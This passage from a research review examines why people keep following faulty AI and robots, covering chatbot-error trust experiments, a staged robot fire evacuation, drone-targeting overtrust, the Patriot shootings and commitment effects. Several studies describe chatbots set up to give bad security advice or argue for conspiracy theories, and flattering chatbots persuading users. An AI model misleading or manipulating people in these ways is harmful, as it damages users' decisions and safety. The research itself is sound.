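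In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid people for right answers and gave them feedback on each problem. People then followed the chatbot's wrong answers less often, but those answers still made them less accurate. Because people received payment and feedback together, the experiment can't show which of them helped. The chatbot was also right some of the time, so continuing to consult it was more sensible than it would have been if the chatbot had always been wrong.

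### A lasting loss of confidence

An earlier experiment found that a short run of errors can do lasting damage to users' trust. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, showed people 60 questions with made-up premises, so that nobody could know the answers. Each question came with a simulated AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage. Participants judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement, and then learned the truth.

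Normally the system was right 70% of the time and showed higher confidence when it was right. For one group, the researchers made it give five wrong answers with high confidence after the first ten questions, then returned it to normal. People in that group bet about 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents for people who never saw the five errors. The group that saw the errors also earned less per question afterwards, 4.0 cents compared with 5.2.

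The researchers then varied the number of confident errors. A single error had no clear effect. Bets fell as the number rose to five, but more than five did not lower them further. People who had seen five errors were still betting 5.3 cents in the last 20 questions, compared with 6.8 cents for people who had seen none. By then they had relearned how to read the system, judging it correctly 90% of the time compared with 92% for the other group, but they were still reluctant to bet on it. *Rel-A.I* (2024) similarly found that people's earlier interactions with a language model change how much they rely on the same expression of certainty.

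This result is compatible with what Jones and colleagues found, although the two look like opposites. A modest loss of confidence can lower a bet by a cent or two but may not change which of two options someone picks. The bets also measured how sure people were of their own judgement of the system, including judgements that it was wrong, so a drop of 2 cents in 7 doesn't mean that people deferred to it 29% less. The simulated AI also gave no arguments. In both studies, revealed errors reduced the system's influence but left much of it in place.

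### A security chatbot that turned bad

People also follow bad advice when doing practical tasks, including some who say they distrust it. Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025), in *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, asked 15 people to imagine that a new employer had sent them a laptop to set up at home. They had to complete five security tasks on a working copy of Windows, with a chatbot to advise them. For the first three tasks, the chatbot gave mostly sound advice. For the last two, the researchers secretly swapped in a version trained to give bad advice. Depending on the task, it recommended using passwords of three or four characters, running several antivirus programs at once, leaving the disk unencrypted, turning off the screen lock or opening risky network ports.

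Eight of the 15 people followed all the bad advice, four followed some and three followed none. With so few participants, the true share who would follow all of it could be anywhere from about 30% to 75%. The paper also reports that people followed the advice in 16 of the 30 bad-advice tasks. That total doesn't quite fit, because the eight people who followed all the advice had two tasks each, which would account for all 16 and leave none for the four who followed some.

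Nobody told the participants that the advice was bad, so they could only recognise it from what they already knew. The chatbot told six people to turn off the screen lock or greatly delay it, and five of them distrusted it on that task. The researchers classified six people's ratings on the antivirus task, and four of those people trusted the chatbot, perhaps because two layers of protection sound better than one.

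Recognising one piece of bad advice didn't always make people wary of the next. One participant gave the chatbot the lowest trust rating after the screen-lock task because it couldn't justify its advice. On the next task, the same person raised the rating to three out of five and made a password from a person's name and a pet's name, much as the chatbot had suggested. Another participant trusted the chatbot more after it recommended turning off the screen lock, apparently because its directions to the settings menu were accurate. Lit and colleagues suspect that people took correct directions as a sign that the advice was sound.

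Others followed the advice while doubting it. One participant, who had never configured a firewall and had no better plan, followed the chatbot's instructions and then wrote, "I have little confidence in their correctness".

The study made it unusually hard to refuse the chatbot's advice. The written instructions told participants to complete each task based on that advice, they had no internet access to check it, and they knew that researchers were watching. One participant gave "because I was told to use it" as the reason for a middling trust rating. Lit and colleagues reply that an employee with a company chatbot would be under similar pressure. That is fair, but it means the study is better evidence about obedience at work than about what people do when they are free to stop using a chatbot.

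The version of the chatbot that was meant to be reliable also made unplanned mistakes. It told some people that they could run two antivirus programs if they used one only for manual scans, which the researchers consider inadvisable. None of them showed any sign of doubting this advice.

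## Do people notice the errors in front of them?

People miss many AI errors that they could catch. Unless somebody points a mistake out, it lowers a person's opinion of the AI only if she doubts the answer, finds something to test it against, concludes that it is wrong, and counts the mistake against the AI. If she manages each of these four steps 70% of the time, given that she has managed the earlier ones, only 0.7⁴, or 24%, of the AI's mistakes will affect her opinion. When an experimenter reveals the correct answers, only the last step remains, which helps explain why feedback made such a difference in the experiments by Jones and colleagues.

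### Doubting the answer

Fluent writing gives readers little reason to check it. Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots* summarises a study by the university's communication scientists in which users rated an eloquent AI system that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers. The users may have missed the errors, or they may have noticed some but liked the style enough to make up for them.

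*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment at Penn State with more blatant errors. Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one question from a prepared list and got back incorrect information, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. People who used a highly conversational version found the information more credible than did people who used a less conversational one.

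Most adults know enough to doubt the claim about ginger, so participants could have noticed at least that error. The experiment shows that style changed how credible they found false advice, but not that most of them believed it, because a rating can go up and still be low. Sundar thinks conversational answers persuade people partly because they seem tailored to the person's question.

Having an answer on the screen can also keep people from admitting they don't know. In one of the film-trivia experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, 310 people answered questions with no money at stake, and half of them could click to see one of three wrong answers that a language model had produced earlier. People without the AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, and people with it declined 3%. Across all the unpaid groups, accuracy was 27.5% without the AI and 9.2% with it. In the one experiment that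 measured confidence, unpaid participants averaged 30 out of 100 without the AI and 76 with it.

Three of the experiments also tested the effect of putting money at stake.

| Experiment | Money at stake? | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People rated their confidence | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
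| Paid group saw a reminder of the stakes at every question | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| AI's answer appeared without a click | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Payment raised accuracy among people with the AI by five to seven percentage points, but they still scored well below people without it.

Participants may have been delegating sensibly to a tool they expected to be reliable. Marcoccia and colleagues rule this out because the advice was almost always wrong, but the participants didn't know that. Someone who has no idea what colour the turtle is, and who expects a chatbot to be right about three times in four, should take its answer and feel about 75% confident in it, which is roughly what people did. That expectation was reasonable, since the newer models the researchers tried were often right on five of the six questions.

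The scores of people without the AI show that most participants also couldn't have caught these errors from memory. But accuracy was 18 percentage points lower with the AI, so on at least 18 questions in every 100, people who used it gave a wrong answer where they would have been right alone. Some of those right answers would have been lucky guesses, for example about the colour of a football kit, so 18 in 100 may overstate how many errors people could have recognised.

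People can sometimes spot false answers when they have a reason to look for them. Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) had 419 people judge genuine answers and answers with minor or major fabrications, with or without a warning that the content might be inaccurate. People who saw the warning rated the fabricated answers as less accurate, but not the genuine ones. If the warning had only made them more suspicious in general, they would have rated both lower.

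### Errors that a quick check would reveal

Shaw and Nave provide the best evidence that people miss errors they could catch, because participants could have exposed the wrong answers by working through the problems. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but the tempting answer is 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the pair $1.20. When the researchers set their chatbot to be wrong, it gave the tempting answer with a short justification.

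In the first experiment, 121 people solved seven such problems alone, while 238 others could open the chatbot whenever they liked. The second group opened it on just over half of the problems. After opening it, they followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time.

Some of these people couldn't have solved the problem anyway, but we can roughly estimate how many errors they could have caught. People without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the problems, and people with a faulty one available solved 31.5%, or about 14 fewer per 100. The second group opened the chatbot on about 53 of every 100 problems. If the whole loss came from those 53, then on 27% of them (14/53) people accepted a wrong answer that they would have avoided alone. They rejected the wrong answer on another 20%. So they could have caught the error on at most 47% of the problems where they opened the chatbot,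 and they missed it in more than half of those cases.

People who followed a wrong answer also don't seem to have sensed anything wrong. In the same experiment, average confidence was 77% among people with the chatbot and 65% among people without it, and it didn't fall significantly when the chatbot was wrong on more problems. In a later experiment, participants rated their confidence after each problem and were about as sure when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right. If they had noticed the errors and deferred anyway, their confidence should have been lower on those problems.

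Lack of time may have made the errors harder to catch. In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per problem. They followed 72% of the wrong answers and 67% of the right ones, while people without a time limit followed 75% and 80%. The difference in how well the two groups told right answers from wrong ones could be due to chance (p = 0.10). Across the three experiments, people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were better at rejecting wrong answers, and people who said they trusted AI were worse at it.

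Having the chatbot still helped on average in the first experiment. It was right about half the time, and people who had it solved about 51% of the problems, compared with 46% for people who worked alone.

### Looking for evidence

Many people don't look for evidence elsewhere when they can't settle a question in their heads. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted plausible errors in a chatbot's answers and recorded how 77 people used those answers. Participants could have caught every kind of error by using common sense when ranking items by their importance for survival, the article itself when summarising it, and an online search when planning a trip. A search engine was available next to the task.

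People who let few errors through tended to read the task carefully before starting and to edit what they pasted. Those who let many through often skipped the reading and copied whole sections at once. Some of them hesitated over a planted error and asked the chatbot follow-up questions, but then accepted its answers. Questioning the same chatbot seldom provides independent evidence of whether it was right.

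These behaviours are only correlated with catching errors, so making people read the task first might not help them catch more. The researchers also told participants to use the chatbot and set time limits that made them depend on it. That made checking harder than it would be for someone planning a real trip at home.

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) found that people kept relying on a chatbot even when they had fact-checking tools available. Some people always checked its answers and others never did. Making the chatbot warmer led people to agree with more of its incorrect answers. People who consulted additional AI sources were more accurate, perhaps because the other systems made different mistakes, or just because careful people consult more sources.

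In the Penn State experiment, McVerry reports, nearly half of the participants who could click a button to check the assistant's claims did so. Only those who checked came to trust the assistant less, though it had given the rest the same false information.

### Clues inside the answer

A person who doesn't know a subject can still find clues in how consistent an answer is. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT on questions such as whether collecting rainwater is illegal in Colorado. The participants treated contradictions as a sign that an answer was unreliable, and they looked for sources to check the details.

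The researchers then gave 308 people difficult factual questions with answers from a fictional language model called Theta. They varied whether the answer was right, whether it came with an explanation and whether it came with links to sources. Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Links also made people more likely to accept right answers, though less so than explanations, and less likely to accept wrong ones. People accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or absent.

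Contradictions are useful because a reader can spot one without knowing the subject. If a chatbot lists three Summer Olympics in Paris and two in Tokyo, then concludes that Tokyo has hosted more, a reader can see the error from the list alone.

The finding about links is better supported than the one about contradictions. Kim and colleagues chose which answers had links, but they used contradictions that language models had happened to produce, so the answers containing them may have differed in other ways. Links help people catch an error only if someone opens them and finds something relevant, and the researchers cite an earlier study in which people rarely clicked on them. The invented court cases that Feldman filed also looked like sources, and he didn't look them up before filing them.

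A wrong answer with a consistent explanation is therefore harder to catch than the same answer without one, and chatbots usually explain their answers even when no one asks. Kim and colleagues suggest that chatbots do this because people prefer longer answers and developers train the models on people's preferences.

### Agreement as a stand-in for accuracy

People who can't check an AI's answer may judge the AI by how often it agrees with them, as they do with human advisers. Lu and Yin (2021) found that when people had no feedback on a machine-learning model's performance, they relied on it more if it agreed with them on questions they felt sure about.

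This method is sensible when people's confidence is justified. Suppose someone is right 95% of the time on the two-option questions she feels sure about, and her errors are independent of the AI's. An AI that is 90% accurate will agree with her on 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 86% of those questions, while one that guesses at random will agree with her on 50%. A few dozen questions are usually enough to tell the two apart.

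Now suppose she feels just as sure but is right only 55% of the time, like participants answering the tricky questions in Jones and colleagues' experiments. The good AI will agree with her on 54% of the questions, and the one that guesses will agree on 50%. She would need several hundred questions to tell which AI she had.

People who judge an AI by how often it agrees with them can also miss its errors on unfamiliar subjects. Suppose an AI is 98% accurate on the subjects a user knows well and 50% accurate on the ones she doesn't. It will agree with her on 93% of the questions she feels sure about, so she will reasonably think highly of it. But she will mostly use it on the subjects she doesn't know, because she has little need to ask about the others. Half of its answers there are wrong, but she has no firm opinions to compare them with, so she could use it for months and notice almost none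 of its mistakes.

The method also fails when the person and the AI make the same mistake. The faulty chatbot in Shaw and Nave's experiments gave the answer that comes to mind first. A participant who had already thought of 10 cents for the ball would have seen the chatbot agree with her and had less reason to check the sum. An AI that made an odd mistake, such as pricing the ball at 37 cents, would probably have fooled fewer people. So people may follow wrong advice as often as they did in these experiments mainly when the error is one they are prone to make themselves.

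### Counting the mistake against the AI

People may come away with a higher opinion of an AI that has misled them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model instructed to argue either for or against the theory. Both versions changed people's beliefs substantially. Those who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the model as more informative and collaborative, and reported more trust in AI, than those who heard the case against it.

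Participants had started out unsure, so few could have refuted the model's claims from memory, though they could have looked them up. Having noticed no errors, they judged the model by how helpful the conversation had seemed. A later correction reversed the effect on their beliefs, so they did respond to the evidence once they had it.

In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, some of the 450 participants didn't have to notice the errors themselves, because they learned after each problem whether their answer was right. These participants also earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer. Everyone also solved one problem without the chatbot, for comparison.

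| | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the chatbot when it was right | 88% | 92% |
| Followed the chatbot when it was wrong | 80% | 58% |
| Solved the problem without a chatbot | 42% | 64% |
| Solved it with a correct chatbot available | 69% | 81% |
| Solved it with a faulty chatbot available | 31% | 46% |

People who received payment and feedback rejected about twice as many of the chatbot's wrong answers as the other group, but still followed more than half of them. They also followed right answers slightly more often. They seem to have examined each answer more carefully, since trusting the chatbot less in general would have made them follow fewer right answers too. Much of that extra care was probably effort for the money, because they also did far better on the problem they solved alone, where the chatbot's record didn't matter.

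The chatbot, which was wrong half the time, improved results only for the group without payment or feedback. That group solved 50% of the problems when they could use it and 42% when they couldn't. People who had both payment and feedback solved 63% with it and 64% without it.

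## Do people obey a faulty machine because they treat it as an authority?

Most of the evidence suggests that people follow a faulty machine because they think it knows something they don't, though some may follow it because it seems to be in charge. Researchers at Georgia Tech proposed the authority explanation in 2016, after everyone in an experiment followed a robot that had just led half of them by a roundabout route.

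### A guide robot in a staged fire

For the Georgia Tech study *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016), Paul Robinette and his colleagues had 26 people follow a robot to a meeting room. The robot had arms that lit up and the words "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side. A hidden researcher controlled it. It led 13 people straight to the room and took the other 13 on a detour. In some cases, it entered the wrong room and circled twice before going to the right one.

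Once a participant was in the meeting room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. The participant opened the door and saw the robot pointing towards an unfamiliar exit at the back of the building. The way they had come in was still open and marked with exit signs. All 26 people followed the robot, including the 13 who had seen it take the detour minutes earlier. With only 13 people in that group, the true share who would follow the robot after a detour could be as low as about 75%.

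The researchers then tried worse failures on 16 more people. For several of them, the robot stopped moving on the way to the meeting room and an experimenter said it had broken down. During the fire, it pointed six others to a dark room blocked by furniture. Most of those six did not leave the way they had come in, and some headed for the dark room.

In KUER's 2016 interview *Would You Trust A Robot To Rescue You From A Burning Building?*, Robinette said that 37 of the 42 people followed the robot, two stood beside it, and three went to the front door and asked the experimenter what was going on. So 11 of the 16 people in the follow-up tests followed it.

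Most people seem to follow a robot in a staged evacuation anyway. In *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023), researchers set off a smoke alarm without warning, and about 95% of participants followed a robot towards a distant, less familiar exit. When nearly everyone follows, a mistake can lower people's opinion of the robot a lot without changing what they do, so the 2016 result doesn't show that people ignored the detour.

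### Why did people abandon the robot in simulations?

The same group had found nearly the opposite in computer-simulated evacuations with more than 1,000 people. They concluded that most people follow an emergency robot at first, but most refuse to follow it again after a single mistake.

In *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2015), people followed a robot through a simulated office to a meeting room. A fire alarm then went off, and they had 30 seconds to get out. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017), people went through two mazes and chose each time whether to use a robot guide. In one version they could lose a $1 bonus by taking too long, and in the other they had to imagine that they would die. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*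 (Wagner, 2021) describes a later simulation in which some people also saw a crowd running the other way.

| Experiment | Followed after good guidance | Followed after poor guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Real building, staged fire | 100% | 100% |
| Simulated office fire | 71% | 24% |
| Simulated maze, bonus at stake | 83% | 70% |
| Simulated maze, imagined emergency | 97% | 50% |
| Simulated office, robot leads the way | 75% | 60% |
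| The same, with a crowd running the other way | 45% | under 12% |

The maze figures cover only people who had chosen the robot the first time.

The simulated office fire is the closest match to the experiment in the real building. In both, the robot was labelled as an emergency guide and made a detour on the way to a meeting room, and there was a marked exit nearby. Yet only 24% of people followed the simulated robot after a detour, so the label and the kind of mistake can't explain why everyone followed the real one.

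The instructions may explain part of the difference. When the simulated alarm went off, a message told participants that they could take "ANY path" out and that their choice would not affect their payment. People in the real building had no warning of the emergency, so nobody had told them they could ignore the robot, and the researchers had just asked them to follow it.

The simulation also drew participants' attention to the robot's mistake. When they reached the meeting room, they had to say whether the robot had guided them well and explain their answer. After a detour, 36% said yes, compared with 98% after a direct route. Participants who had just written that the robot guided them poorly would have found the mistake hard to overlook a minute later.

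People in the real building may not have noticed that they had an alternative. Wagner reports in his slides for a talk, *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, that participants focused on the robot and few noticed the exit sign. The simulation, by contrast, displayed an exit sign clearly, and 85% of the people who didn't follow the robot went to the nearby marked exit.

The evidence that stress explains what happened in the real building is poor. According to Wagner's slides, participants there gave the emergency low scores for realism, although they reported more confusion. In the mazes, an imagined threat to life made people less forgiving than a threat to their bonus, but that doesn't rule out the opposite effect in real danger. *The Development of Overtrust* suggests this could happen because people may be more inclined to trust a robot when their safety depends on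 it.

People in the maze experiments also gave their reasons. In the bonus version, 42 of the 60 people whose robot had guided them badly used it again. Of those 42, 15 were curious, nine thought it had done or would do better than they could alone, six expected it to improve and six hadn't realised that it had done badly. In Robinette and colleagues' summary, nobody gave the robot being in charge as a reason. People don't always know why they obey, but the reasons they gave are enough to explain most of the continued use.

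In the pilot tests, some people followed a robot around the maze for more than 15 minutes while it searched everywhere except where the exit was. The researchers dropped that kind of failure because people took too long to recognise it.

### Random advice about a drone strike

People will also follow a machine's advice when they think lives depend on it. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) asked people to identify targets in a simulated drone mission. In each of 12 trials, participants briefly saw eight aerial photographs, each with a symbol that meant either enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer, and they answered again before deciding whether to fire a missile.

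The robot's advice was random, and it disagreed with each participant on half of the trials. In the first experiment, 135 students reversed their identification in 58% of the cases where the robot disagreed. In the second, 423 people online did so in 67%. The students' first answers were right 72% of the time, but after the robot disagreed, their final answers were right only 54% of the time. The online group's accuracy fell from 65% to 41%. Across all 12 trials, accuracy fell roughly half as much, because people almost never changed an answer when the robot agreed.

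The participants never learned whether they or the robot had been right, so they never saw the robot proven wrong. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people might have become suspicious of a robot that disagreed with them half the time, but this was only weak evidence that the robot was faulty. If a person is right 72% of the time and a robot is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, they will disagree on about four trials out of 12, compared with six for this robot.

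The results fit trust in the robot's ability better than obedience. People who rated the robot as more intelligent reversed their answers more often, and the online group rated it 3.8 out of 5 on average for the task and themselves 2.9. These ratings came after the mission, so some people may have raised the robot's score to justify having followed it. But people were also initially less confident in the answers they later reversed than in the ones they kept, with averages of 49 and 66 out of 100 in the first experiment.

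A commanding presence added little to a machine's influence. People reversed 68% of the answers opposed by a humanlike robot that talked, gestured and objected when they disagreed with it, and 65% of those opposed by a plain machine that showed its advice in a text box. In the first experiment, a life-sized robot in the room had no more influence than the same robot projected on a wall. This makes physical presence a less likely explanation for the Georgia Tech result, although the drone experiments didn't test whether physical presence makes people more forgiving of a mistake they have seen.

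Participants were also more reluctant to change an answer from "civilians" to "enemies" than the reverse, so they still considered what would happen if the robot was wrong.

### The Patriot shootings

The Patriot missile crews who shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 had already seen faulty displays, so they had better reason to doubt their equipment than anyone in the drone experiments. A witness quoted in The Register (2004) described screens that showed nonexistent targets and identified American aircraft as incoming missiles. He was once in a command post when a representative of Raytheon, the manufacturer, ran in shouting "Don't shoot!"

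The crews' training, rather than the machine's authority, may explain why they obeyed it. According to MIT Technology Review, a Pentagon task force found that the operating procedure was largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. This would make sense in a heavy missile attack, when crews have little time to check each target. The training simulators had not covered false targets, according to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004). The crews were therefore obeying the army as well as the machine, and had little practice in recognising this kind of failure.

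Some operators may also have missed the warning signs. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* reports that Michael Vane, the general in charge of air defence artillery, worried both about "unwarranted trust in automation" and that crews were not taking in what their displays showed. John Hawley, the psychologist who later led the army's effort to improve crews' vigilance, attributes the shootings to a complex mix of human and machine failures.

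Hawley's report for the Army Research Laboratory puts friendly fire at 18% of Patriot's engagements during the main combat phase of the war. Even if every other engagement was justified, the system was right only 82% of the time when it fired, below the 90% threshold calculated earlier. The crews couldn't have known this figure in advance, but the faulty displays gave them reason to ask for more evidence before firing.

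### Where the authority explanation comes from

Researchers at Georgia Tech suggested that the robot had become an "authority figure" that people were more likely to trust under time pressure. Wagner later recommended that evacuation robots be designed to appear authoritative, with emergency lights and forceful gestures, so that people will leave a burning building instead of assuming the alarm is false.

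The idea that people obey authority against their own judgement comes largely from Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale in the early 1960s. An experimenter told participants to give a man increasingly severe electric shocks. The shocks were fake, but in the best-known version, 26 of 40 people continued to the highest level. Milgram thought people facing a legitimate authority stop feeling responsible for what they do and see themselves as carrying out someone else's wishes. *The Development of Overtrust* similarly suggests that people may follow a robot in an emergency partly because this shifts responsibility away from them.

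The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher have since argued that Milgram's participants were mostly trying to help with research they thought worthwhile. When people hesitated, the experimenter first asked them to continue, then said that the experiment required it, and, if they still refused, told them they had no other choice. In Jerry Burger's partial replication, published in 2009, nobody who heard that final order carried on. This gives their argument some support, since people seem to have continued more readily for the sake of the experiment than when ordered to.

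Robots can get people to do odd things too. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment by Bainbridge and colleagues in which a robot told people to throw books in the trash. People were more likely to comply when the robot was in the room than when it was on a screen. Robinette and colleagues cite an experiment by Salem and colleagues in which people carried out a robot's unusual request even after the robot had made errors. Participants in both experiments may have assumed that the researchers wanted them to comply and that nothing bad would happen.

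Machines also gain authority from the belief that they are objective. Sophie Nightingale, who led a study of 295 people judging whether faces were real or made by AI, warns in Lancaster University's *Why relying on AI may lead to poor decision making* that people may rely on AI too much because they wrongly believe that technology removes bias. This authority differs from a fire warden's because it comes from perceived neutrality instead of position.

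Pilots can be much more likely to follow a wrong instruction when it comes from an automated system. Jovchevski and colleagues describe an older experiment in which pilots in a simulated engine fire had a checklist instructing them to shut down the wrong engine. Of the pilots using an automated checklist, 75% did so, even though the cockpit instruments contradicted it, compared with 25% of those using a traditional checklist.

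But such errors may come mainly from people using automation to save themselves the effort of checking, rather than from a belief that computers are superior. Linda Skitka and colleagues argued for this explanation, having found only a weak link between that belief and following wrong advice. In their earlier work, the belief strongly predicted compliance when the contradictory evidence was easy to see. So the belief may matter most when people notice a conflict and have to choose between the machine and the evidence, while saving effort explains why they often don't notice the conflict.

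### What each explanation predicts after an error

If people obey a machine because of its role, a mistake should make little difference, because the machine keeps that role, just as a fire warden does after taking a wrong turn. But obedience should collapse when an equal authority contradicts the machine. In one of Milgram's variations, two experimenters gave opposite orders, and nearly everyone immediately stopped giving shocks.

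If people are mainly cooperating with the experimenter, they should follow a faulty robot for as long as they think the experimenter wants them to. If they believe machines are objective, seeing an error should shock them and sharply reduce their reliance, as it did when people saw a forecasting algorithm make mistakes in experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues. If they think the machine knows more than they do, they should weigh its mistakes and their other sources of information.

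The simulations fit this last prediction best. In Wagner's, without a crowd, a mistake by the robot reduced the share of people who followed it from 75% to 60%. When people could see a crowd going the other way, the same mistake reduced the share from 45% to under 12%. A crowd has no official role, but it might know where the exit is. The mistake had a much larger effect when people had somebody else to follow, which also suggests that a lack of alternatives keeps people following faulty machines.

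A short message could also win people back. In the simulated office fire, when a robot that had made a detour displayed "This exit is closer" during the emergency, about as many people followed it as followed a robot that hadn't made one. The exits were about equally far away, but people didn't check. An empty speech bubble had no significant effect, so attracting attention wasn't enough. But an apology or a promise to do better also worked during the emergency, and neither gave people any information about the exits.

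Nobody in the real building left by the familiar door after the detour, which makes the result harder to explain as a judgement about the robot's knowledge. People probably followed the robot partly to cooperate with the experimenter and partly because they overlooked the exit sign. Both factors may also have affected the follow-up tests, although an experimenter's remark that the robot had broken down should have weakened any impression that the researchers endorsed it.

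People sometimes comply with robots even when they don't know they are in an experiment. Wagner describes a study by Booth and colleagues in which a robot asked students to let it through a secure door. When it had an excuse for coming in, 80% let it in, although they had recently received security warnings. Of the 15 who said they had wondered whether it was carrying a bomb, 13 let it in anyway. Trust in an experimenter can't explain this, and authority doesn't explain it well either, because the robot was asking for a favour and the students may have been polite or curious.

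People are more doubtful of a machine's authority on moral questions. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decisions, participants with a robot adviser often questioned whether it understood right and wrong. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None of them mentioned following its advice blindly, and those who agreed with it gave their own reasons. These are self-reports, which don't measure how much the advice influenced them, but they suggest that people don't regard a machine as an authority on everything.

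Language models don't seem to gain much by claiming authority, either. In the conversations that Jones and colleagues analysed, chatbots that explicitly appealed to authority were less likely to persuade people, unlike those that flattered them. This may be because chatbots cited authorities mainly when their other arguments were failing. People can also treat a chatbot as an expert even if it doesn't cite one. But if people followed the chatbots mainly out of a wish to obey, those that appealed to authority should have been more persuasive.

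## Do earlier reliance and ready excuses shield an AI from its mistakes?

Excuses probably make some of an AI's mistakes count less against it, but there is little direct evidence that people defend an AI because they have relied on it before. Psychologists have found that people stand by their past choices in many situations that don't involve machines. Experiments with AI have mostly tested the simpler question of whether early successes make later errors matter less.

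### Defending an earlier choice

People sometimes put more into a failing project because they chose it themselves, a pattern called escalation of commitment. In an experiment in Barry Staw's 1976 paper, *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, 240 business students played an executive allocating research money. Some chose which of two company divisions would get $10 million, while others learned that a predecessor had already chosen. Staw told them that the chosen division had since done well or badly, then asked them to split another $20 million between the two divisions. Students whose own choice had failed gave that division about $13 million. The other groups gave the chosen division $8 million to $9.5 million.

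A failing division's need for money doesn't explain the result well, because students who had inherited a failing division saw the same need and gave less. Strong belief in the division doesn't explain it well either. Such belief should also have made students generous when their choice succeeded, but they then gave only slightly more than students who had inherited a successful division.

Cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash, is one explanation for this behaviour. In 1959, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had students spend an hour on tedious tasks, such as turning pegs, and then paid them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that it was fun. The students who received $1 later rated the tasks as more enjoyable than those who received $20. Unlike $20, $1 was too little to justify lying, so the students who received it seem to have eased their discomfort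 by coming to believe the lie. Someone who has sent her boss a chatbot's wrong answer might likewise feel better if she decides the chatbot is usually reliable.

People can also remember a past choice too favourably. In 2000, Mara Mather, Eldar Shafir and Marcia Johnson asked people to choose between pairs of options, such as two job candidates, each with good and bad features. People later tended to credit the option they had chosen with more of the good features and the one they had rejected with more of the bad. In a later experiment, people didn't favour options that the researchers had assigned to them. By analogy, a user might remember the successes of a chatbot she picked and forget its failures.

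All of this evidence comes from human choices that had nothing to do with AI, and some results with machines suggest the opposite. In the memory-test experiment by Yang, Schemanske and Searle, trust in the automated aid fell more after a failure when the person's final answer was also wrong, even though many of those people had presumably followed the aid and so had a choice to defend. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, the always-wrong chatbot lost influence during the first four conversations, although many people had followed it at the start.

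Neither experiment randomly assigned who had relied on the machine. A better test would let half the participants choose between two AIs they knew nothing about, assign an AI to the other half, and then show everyone the same mistakes. If people are only updating a strong prior, both groups should reduce their reliance equally. A smaller reduction among those who chose their AI would be evidence of commitment.

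### Sunk costs and habit

Having paid for an AI might also keep someone using it. The classic evidence for this kind of effect is a theatre experiment that Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer reported in 1985. People buying season tickets were randomly charged either the full price or a discounted one, and those who paid full price went to more plays in the first half of the season. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, the survey about made-up answers, 34% of respondents had a paid AI subscription, but the researchers didn't compare subscribers' reactions with those of people using free versions.

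An experimenter could adapt the theatre design by giving randomly chosen subscribers to an AI a surprise discount, then showing all subscribers the same errors. The discount is unrelated to the AI's accuracy, so if people were only updating their view of its accuracy, both groups should keep using it equally. If those who had paid full price kept using it more, the likely reason would be the money they had spent.

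Habit can keep people using something even when they know it is bad. In a 2011 experiment by David Neal, Wendy Wood and colleagues, cinema-goers with a strong habit of eating popcorn ate about as much when it was a week old as when it was fresh, even though they disliked the stale popcorn. The effect disappeared when they had to eat with their non-dominant hand. Regular chatbot users might likewise open the chatbot before thinking about its earlier mistakes. One respondent in the hallucination survey had become "a bit suspicious" of ChatGPT but didn't use it any less.

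That respondent may have found ChatGPT useful despite its errors. Moving the chatbot to an unfamiliar place on the screen would help distinguish this from habit, because it would interrupt a habit without giving the user new information about accuracy. Someone who kept using the chatbot because she expected good answers would go and find it.

### Early successes and later errors

Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, tested the effect of first impressions by changing only the order of an AI's mistakes. They showed 111 people 40 photographs of insects and similar animals, with labels that supposedly came from an image classifier. Of these labels, 19 were right and 21 were wrong. Some people saw all the correct labels first, and others all the wrong ones. About half of the participants had studied entomology, so they could recognise many of the errors.

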